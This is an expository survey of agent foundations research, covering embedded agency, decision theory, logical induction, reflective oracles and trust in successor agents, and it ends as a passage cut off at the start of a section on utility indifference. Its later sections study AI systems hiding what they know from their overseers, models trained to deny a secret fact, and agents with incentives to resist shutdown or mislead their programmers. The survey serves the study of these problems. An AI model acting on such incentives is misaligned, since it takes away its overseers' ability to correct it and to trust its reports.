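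An agent can also affect the world in ways other than through its chosen actions. In a game that Soares calls Heating Up, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent should crack the box therefore depends on how much heat it gives off while computing. AIXI cannot represent this effect, because in its model the world responds only to the actions that the agent sends out. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, calls reasoners with such a strict boundary between themselves and the world "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

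Soares and Fallenstein call the missing theory naturalized induction. It would have to define which possible worlds contain a given agent, what counts as learning about them well, and how to favour simple worlds. Solomonoff's theory defines all three precisely for an agent outside the world, but for an agent inside it, even what it means for one program to "contain" another has proved hard to define.

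Nobody can run AIXI, just as nobody can build Shannon's full chess tree. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which began as a series of illustrated blog posts in 2018, criticizes AIXI instead for defining rationality only for an agent far bigger than its world. A real agent has to reason about a world it cannot compute, so it faces logical uncertainty.

Part of the problem has a solution. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so two AIXIs in the same world cannot consider correct hypotheses about each other. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano devised a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. If both yes and no would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. With such an oracle, an agent can treat other agents like itself as ordinary parts of the world.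 In a 2016 paper, Jan Leike (later the lead author of the reward-modeling agenda), Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give agents what game theorists call a grain of truth, a nonzero initial probability for the way the other players actually behave.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They also tried a simpler repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They tested it on a very easy world, where the reward always copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's model assigns the rewards it receives a probability that shrinks towards zero. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the proof assumes the worst possible actions and nobody knows whether the agent would ever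 choose them. After a standard correction that makes the probabilities sum to one, the agent does learn any deterministic world.

Reflective oracles still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement. For an agent of realistic size, naturalized induction has no accepted solution, and researchers have not agreed on an exact statement of the problem.

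### Finding the diamond

An agent that predicted its world perfectly would still need to know what its goal refers to. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent whose goal is to produce as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular crystal structure. But the agent's model of the world is a program learned from its observations, and no part of it is labeled "carbon". An atom might correspond to a pattern spread over thousands of variables. If the agent has learned quantum physics, its model might not contain atoms as separate objects. The ontology identification problem is to find a rule that takes a goal stated in one ontology, or set of basic things, and identifies what it refers to in a model built from another.

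An agent could also run into this in the middle of its work, if it replaces its model of physics with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), a paper from MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had already called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent cannot plan towards its goal until it has settled what the goal now means. People seem to get through such changes without much trouble, and they still wanted diamonds after physicists discovered quantum mechanics. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people value things like tables and chairs, which exist in high-level models that don't change when the underlying physics is revised. Even if this is right, it doesn't provide a procedure that anyone could program.

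In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed the problem again in a form closer to machine learning, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the system's internal model may well represent the theft, but the predicted picture will still show the diamond. So the system's developers train a second component, a reporter, to read the internal model and answer the question "is the diamond still there?"

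People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system knows into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that. The two give different answers exactly when the camera has fooled the person, and the training data contains no correct answers for those cases. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training strategies and found a counterexample to each. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a strategy that fails their test might still work on the systems people build.

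Experiments on language models give some support to that hope. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could still usually recover the correct answer. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact while denying they knew it, and several techniques helped an auditor uncover it. In both cases the experimenters had planted the knowledge and could check the answer. An AI system whose concepts no person shares would be much harder to test. Neither ontology identification nor eliciting latent knowledge has a general solution.

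### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Decision theory needs a list of actions, an estimate of what would happen after each, and a rule to pick the best. Soares and Fallenstein think the difficulty is in defining "would happen", because a deterministic program will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the others, the program has to consider what would happen if it did something it does not in fact do.

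Their example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player either cooperates or defects, and neither can influence or observe the other's move. Suppose the payoffs to the agent are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the causal effects of its actions. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's move, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and defects too, and each gets 1.

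Soares and Fallenstein call this a mistake because the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. Two identical programs with identical inputs must produce the same output, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Defenders of causal decision theory, such as the philosopher David Lewis, accept that cooperating agents score higher. They reply that the agent can't change what its copy does, and that whatever the copy does, the agent is one point better off defecting. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about which facts an agent should hold fixed while it considers an action.

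A logical counterfactual would specify which facts to hold fixed. Given a program that in reality outputs "defect", it would determine what every other program would do if this one output "cooperate" instead. For an exact copy, the answer seems obvious. It is less obvious if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's, then cooperating has an expected value of $0.98 \times 2 = 1.96$ and defecting has an expected value of $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 3 = 1.04$. By this calculation, cooperating is better whenever the two players' choices match more than 75 per cent of the time.

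Using one's own choice as evidence in this way is evidential decision theory, and it has a well-known problem. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner gives up smoking, even though quitting does not lower its risk of cancer. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to distinguish the copy, whose choice varies with the agent's decision, from the gene, which is present whatever the agent decides.

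### Programs that read each other's code

For one kind of game, researchers found a way around the problem. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against all other programs. If two such programs play each other, neither side gains by switching programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a stray comment in one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

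Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since each is waiting for a fact about the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The theorem concerns any claim $P$ and any sufficiently strong formal system. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. In symbols, with $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$",

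$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

Let $P$ be the claim that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of $P$, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so $P$ is true. Anyone can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is then provable, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The two programs don't need to look alike, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. An opponent cannot exploit FairBot, provided that the formal system proves only true statements.

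FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. However, no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can always be written to defect in response to some arbitrary feature of the program's code.

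One settled result in this area is that programs with access to each other's code can cooperate robustly without being open to exploitation. Barasz and colleagues noted that this doesn't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, since the setting requires perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations. The 2016 paper extends the logic to programs with bounded resources. The proof is still in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through it again to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium.

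Löb's theorem can also lead an agent that uses proofs to reason about itself to make a bad choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof that taking the five earns more, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. Let $P$ be the claim "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If there were a proof of $P$, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of $P$ would then be true because the program gets 5, and the second half would be true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the five.

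An agent could try to avoid such traps by occasionally acting at random and learning from the results. But a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent that steals as a policy. An agent that learned only from its random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable.

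### Functional decision theory and its critics

MIRI's proposals for a better decision theory start from choosing a policy instead of a single act. In a card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. When she holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws one. On average she loses 50 cents by showing low cards and 25 cents by never showing any. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she does what she would have committed to before the draw, so she keeps a low card hidden. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), another paper by Soares and Fallenstein, concludes that the theory is promising but does not fully solve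 the problem of decision-making.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a related theory for philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. The agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the copy computes the same function, and it smokes because the gene for smoking does not compute that function. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim an advantage over causal and evidential decision theory in a case about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if she expects him to pay once he reaches town. An agent following either rival theory would refuse to pay after the rescue, so the driver leaves it behind.

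The philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of functional decision theory in 2019. In one of his cases, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she foresaw that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that the bomb is there. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left-hand box and die. Defenders accept this and point out that agents who choose the left-hand box almost never find a bomb, so their policy saves 100 dollars in nearly every case. MacAskill answers that this agent already knows the bomb is there. Whether that matters depends on whether one judges a decision by the policy behind it or by its result in the situation at hand, and calculating payoffs cannot settle which standard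 to use.

MacAskill also objected that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes, since two calculators that print different symbols might or might not be doing the same sum. A defender could reply that the agent needs only a workable model of which systems resemble it. That is fair, but it returns to the question Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2014 about what counts as an identical copy. Functional decision theory relies on logical counterfactuals but supplies no general method for working them out. Philosophers do not agree on the theory, or on what an agent should do when facing a copy of itself.

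*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) went back to evidential reasoning. In its theory, an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else in its universe.

Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly at Google that included Hutter, gave these agents a prior that favours simple universes. A universe that runs the same program twice takes less code to describe than one that runs two unrelated programs, so such an agent expects others to resemble it. When it faces a copy of itself, it treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The team proved that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, their behaviour settles into a state where each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The team used reflective oracles to meet that condition,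 so these agents are also idealisations.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Most of these guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. When it isn't, a Bayesian agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, or settle confidently on something false. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which tried to remove that requirement. An agent may have no grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of such possibilities and picks the plan whose worst case among them is best.

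In symbols, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and the value of a plan with return $f$ is

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\, b)} \left( \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b \right).$$

The agent uses the offset $b$ when it learns. When an observation rules out some possible futures, an ordinary Bayesian agent ignores the value its plan would have achieved in them. An infra-Bayesian agent adds that value to $b$, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

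For years this work was almost entirely theoretical. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working proof of concept, reported in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better-paying one was usually a trap with a chance of a catastrophic loss. A Bayesian agent that wrongly started out 99 per cent sure it was in a safe world had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When nearly all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent earned less reward because of its caution. Its median regret, the reward it missed compared with the best policy, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian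 agent.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, which is related to the dilemma against a copy. An agent can take one closed box or take that box plus a visible dollar, and the closed box contains 10 dollars only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the dollar behind. For a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so one box is better above an accuracy of 55 per cent. The agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But the programmers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing left to learn. The experiment doesn't test whether infra-Bayesian methods would help an agent with the much harder problem of discovering which parts of the world are predicting it.

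## Logical uncertainty and trust in a smarter successor

An agent smaller than its world faces logical uncertainty, the third problem in the MIRI agenda. Vingean reflection is a particularly hard case, because the agent cannot compute the behaviour of a smarter agent that it is about to build.

### The machine in the box

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a closed box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. Inside is an extremely complicated Rube Goldberg machine. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box will be unsure where the ball will come out, and probability theory handles that kind of uncertainty well. But a person who knows the machine's exact design can still be unsure, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and an agent faces it whenever it thinks about the consequences of a plan or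 the effects of running a piece of software.

Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a digit of π. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies $\phi$. Probability theory requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of $\phi$ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument forces its probability down to zero. The theory thus rules out a probability of about 10 per cent, which is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't computed the digit.

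Soares and Fallenstein split the problem in two. The first part, "impossible possibilities", is about which scenarios a reasoner should spread its probability over. Given the machine's design, the ball can come out of only one chute, so the scenario where it comes out of the other contains a hidden contradiction. In the standard approach, a scenario is any way of labelling every sentence of a formal language true or false without contradiction. A limited reasoner cannot recognise every contradiction, but it can keep each labelling until it finds a contradiction in it.

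The second part, "logical priors", is about how much probability each scenario should get at the start. Calculation alone will never reduce the scenarios to one, because no consistent list of axioms that a program could write out settles every question in arithmetic (Gödel's incompleteness theorem). In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. Some of the properties people wanted also conflict. A reasoner that has checked more and more cases of a general law should presumably approach certainty that the law holds, but no computable method can do this and also have beliefs that become fully consistent in the limit.

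### Prices on sentences

Garrabrant and his four co-authors, all at MIRI, proposed a partial solution called logical induction. They required only that nobody with limited computing power be able to make a fortune by betting against the reasoner, rather than writing down a prior.

Each sentence $\phi$ becomes a share worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the reasoner publishes a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which is also its probability for $\phi$, and it has to buy and sell at that price. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. For example, by day $n$ it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of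 $n$.

On any given day, the published theorems leave many labellings of the sentences open. Each open labelling puts a value on the trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if the set of all these values,

$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ still open on day } n \right\},$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ is a labelling. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can make an unlimited profit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

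Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has spent $50 by then, which is the most it could have lost. From then on, each share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit can grow without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never get settled. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of $\phi$ and $\psi$ is true but prove neither separately. At prices of 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the theorem "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears, these twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every open labelling. If the prices stayed that low, a trader could keep buying such bundles at a profit forever, so in the long run the two prices must add up to at least a dollar.

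### A distant digit of π

Now take one new sentence each day of the form "the $N$th digit of π is a 7", where $N$ grows so quickly with $n$ that no trader can compute the digit in time. Suppose the market prices these sentences at 20 cents. If one in ten of the digits is a 7, a trader that sells a share of each takes in 20 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. Over a thousand shares it makes about $100. At a price of 5 cents, a trader could buy instead and make about 5 cents per share. Neither strategy works at 10 cents. (The trader has to limit the number of shares it holds on digits nobody has computed yet, because until then its accounts include the case where every one of them goes against it.)

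Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day $n$ approaches 0.1 if the digits look random to the traders, meaning that no rule a trader could use picks out in advance a set of digits with more or fewer 7s than one in ten. Mathematicians believe something like this about π but have not proved it. If such a rule existed, the prices would have to follow it. When the deductive process works out a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 1.

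### Why such prices exist

The main theorem is that a program can compute prices of this kind. The program has two parts. One part, the trading firm, goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding another each day, and merges them into one large trader. It gives the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can lose is then

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

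dollars. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the firm. The other part, the market maker, examines the firm's strategy each day and searches for prices at which the firm would make almost nothing. The firm's total profit therefore stays bounded, and no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The market maker can always find such prices because Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if the price is below 50 cents, so buyers make money, and false otherwise, so sellers do. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at every price. Continuity rules out such a trader, because one that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Over a long series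 of such self-referring sentences, the price comes so close to 50 cents that no trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

### Properties and limits of logical inductors

Researchers had proposed many properties that good reasoning about logic ought to have. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen and show that their algorithm has the first twelve, most of which follow from the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. The main ones are these:

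- Prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- Prices pick up patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The claim that it does so on input $n$ is quick to write down, and the price of that claim on day $n$ approaches 1 even if running the program would take until long afterwards.
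- Among sentences priced at about 80 cents, about 80 per cent are true, as long as the proportion settles down at all.
- A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute never ends up at 0 or 1.
- Given unlimited time, the prices predict sequences of bits about as well as Solomonoff's method does.
- The prices become accurate about the reasoner's own current prices.

A lot follows from this one condition, which is decent evidence that it captures part of good logical reasoning. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used a similar argument, about bets that guarantee a loss, to support ordinary probability theory.

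Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm must simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices that satisfy all of them. It also doesn't identify which questions are worth computing, and it is unclear whether it gives good answers about the logical counterfactuals that decision theory needs.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. No one can compute in advance how long the prices of theorems take to become accurate, either. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents if it were a theorem, and could do the same for every threshold closer to a dollar. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while also watching for a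 day when its price was too low for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof stays some distance below a dollar. Together, the searches would be a mechanical test of what is provable, and no such test exists.

### Trusting an agent one cannot predict

Soares and Fallenstein think people will probably build a generally intelligent agent that then improves itself or builds a smarter one, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. If so, the outcome depends on how well the first agent judges its successor.

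The first agent cannot check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know the successor's choices, and the successor would not be any smarter. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general that has to run an entire war. Existing methods could verify that the drone obeys rules of engagement, but the general's value lies in strategies that nobody has thought of. The first agent therefore needs some reason to trust its successor without predicting its specific choices.

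Classical Bayesian decision theory does not help here, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because it assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it can also predict exactly what that self will do.

Soares and Fallenstein began with formal logic because engineers use formal methods when they need very high confidence, as with autopilot software. Ideally, a parent agent could conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound because its own reasoning is sound and the successor thinks in a similar way.

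### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem, which implies that two FairBots cooperate, also blocks this argument. By the theorem, a consistent formal system $T$ that can handle arithmetic can prove $\Box P \to P$, meaning that $P$ is true if $T$ proves it, only if $T$ already proves $P$. As Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, taking $P$ to be a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

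Suppose a parent and its successor both use $T$, and each takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Let $S(b)$ be the claim that action $b$ is safe.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor takes action $b$, then $\Box S(b)$.
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove that if the successor takes $b$, then $S(b)$.
3. The natural way to get from the first statement to the second is to prove $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every $b$.
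4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this for a given $b$ only if it proves $S(b)$ outright.
5. The parent would therefore have to prove every one of those actions safe in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

Changing $T$ so that its axioms imply that all of its own proofs are correct would be worse. It would then prove $\Box P \to P$ even where $P$ is "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, it would also prove that every action is safe.

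A similar problem affects other formal accounts of knowledge and belief. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics in which an agent believes whatever is provable, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from these three assumptions when sentences can refer to the agent's own beliefs. Such self-reference makes those logics inconsistent, and the paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction.

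### What the partial answers give up

The parent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. If the parent uses $T$ plus the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses $T$ alone. But that successor can only trust agents that use a still weaker system. If an agent starts with ten such axioms, one on top of another, its descendants lose one each generation and have none left after ten.

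Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that avoid this decline. They called them tiling agents because each would approve a successor of the same design, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Their 2013 paper contains some partial constructions, which *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes as clever but with "a nonstandard flavor". Demski and Garrabrant add that results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as satisficing, which means aiming for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

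*Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers the simpler option of forbidding the second agent to act. The agent then serves as a theorem-proving assistant, and the paper has already shown how to trust its conclusions. For a system meant to operate on its own, this restriction defeats most of the purpose of building a successor.

Logical induction offers a third answer, which replaces proof with high confidence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, start from the condition

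$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \Pr\nolimits_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If the reasoner learns that it will later give $\phi$ a probability above $p$, it should give $\phi$ at least about $p$ now. This requirement is stronger than expecting one's probability to stay the same on average. A reasoner that is 50 per cent sure of $\phi$ could expect no change on average and still be convinced that its later self will believe $\phi$ if it is false and reject it if it is true.

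The condition as written fails for the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below $p$". A reasoner that learns the later probability is above $p$ knows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the present reasoner see its future probabilities only with limited precision, and prove that logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs in this weaker sense. The theorem covers only later probabilities from the same program, so it does not apply to a successor that has a new design and acts on its beliefs.

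### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles also deal with self-reference through probability. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

A program could query the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle randomly answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

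No computer can implement such an oracle exactly. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that one can choose an oracle that is limit computable. A program can then keep revising its guess at the oracle's answers until the guess is as close as anyone likes, but nobody can compute how long that will take. Reflective oracles also help less with Vingean reflection than with games, because all the agents consult the same oracle and none has to trust another that can work out things it cannot.

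Researchers have still made good use of these oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies for players who may not know which game they are in. Their play settles close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The same methods produce an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues needed a special version of the oracle, whose answers must match the predictions of a reasoner that itself relies on those answers. They used a fixed-point argument to show that such an oracle exists.

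Kusum applies reflective oracles to a weakness in Solomonoff's method. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the ordinary version of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even this, though a normalised version succeeds. With a reflective oracle, the predictor can consider hypotheses that consult the predictor itself. One such hypothesis, $\nu$, applies the copying rule to every second bit and repeats the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. Kusum proves that for the predictor $\xi$ and any sequence of bits $\alpha$,

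$$\sum_{t \le n} \log \frac{\nu(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})}{\xi(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})} \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe $\nu$ to someone who has the predictor, and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the lead that $\nu$ builds up over the predictor, and it stays bounded however long the sequence runs. The two tie on the unpredictable bits, so the predictor has to learn the copying rule on the others.

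### Relevance to trained networks

Neural networks do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, and developers decide whether to trust a new model mostly by testing it. Soares and Fallenstein anticipate the objection that these results are artefacts of formal logic, and reply that many of the Gödelian obstacles also appear in early probabilistic logics. Garrabrant and colleagues make a broader case in their 2017 paper. They accept that practical systems will use heuristics and approximations, but they think such systems will be easier to make reliable if scientists can relate the approximations to an ideal algorithm known to behave well.

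Two later papers apply this work to the kinds of AI system now in use. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as one of two formal limits on language models that improve themselves. Its construction requires only that the model trust its successor approximately and over a limited period, not that it fully verify itself. Levine, who wants to recruit mathematicians to AI safety, suggests that an agent meeting an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to estimate the probability that the program will cooperate, before finding a proof either way.

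The sceptical case is stronger against the theorems than against the questions behind them. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, so it does not stop a network from being 99 per cent confident in its successor on the basis of test results. Logical induction is hard to apply to a real network because its criterion concerns an endless sequence of prices, which no finite set of answers could meet or fail. Levine acknowledges that the FairBot argument needs programs that can read and understand each other's code, while current training produces systems that their own engineers often cannot understand except by reading the text the systems generate while reasoning. The Vingean principle does apply to trained networks, because tests cover only situations the tester thought of, and a smarter successor may meet others.

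Even for programs that do search for proofs, it is unclear how much computation trust would take. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof language Lean to check proofs of FairBot-style cooperation. But the length of the proofs matters to any agent with a deadline. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of $P$ might be, given a proof of $\Box P \to P$ that is $k$ symbols long. His list of open problems includes finding an explicit polynomial bound on this length, even for one standard proof system.

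## Accepting correction and limiting side effects

Soares and Fallenstein discuss agents that accept correction and agents that change little beyond what their task requires, both under the heading of error tolerance. Either property would limit the damage from a badly chosen goal. Amodei and colleagues list side effects as their first problem and call shutdown an interesting problem in its own right.

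### The shutdown problem

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when people try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that it should not deceive its programmers, that it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that any agent it builds should be corrigible too. They could not formalise all of this, so they studied a toy version with a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

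1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. has no incentive to press it or to get someone else to press it;
4. builds only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximises $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that an agent with nearly any goal has some reason to avoid. They did not expect anyone to fit a real agent with the shutdown button.

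They also rejected two obvious fixes. The first is to penalise deception. An agent that still benefits when its programmers believe something false has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Such an agent, if told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off.

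### Utility indifference

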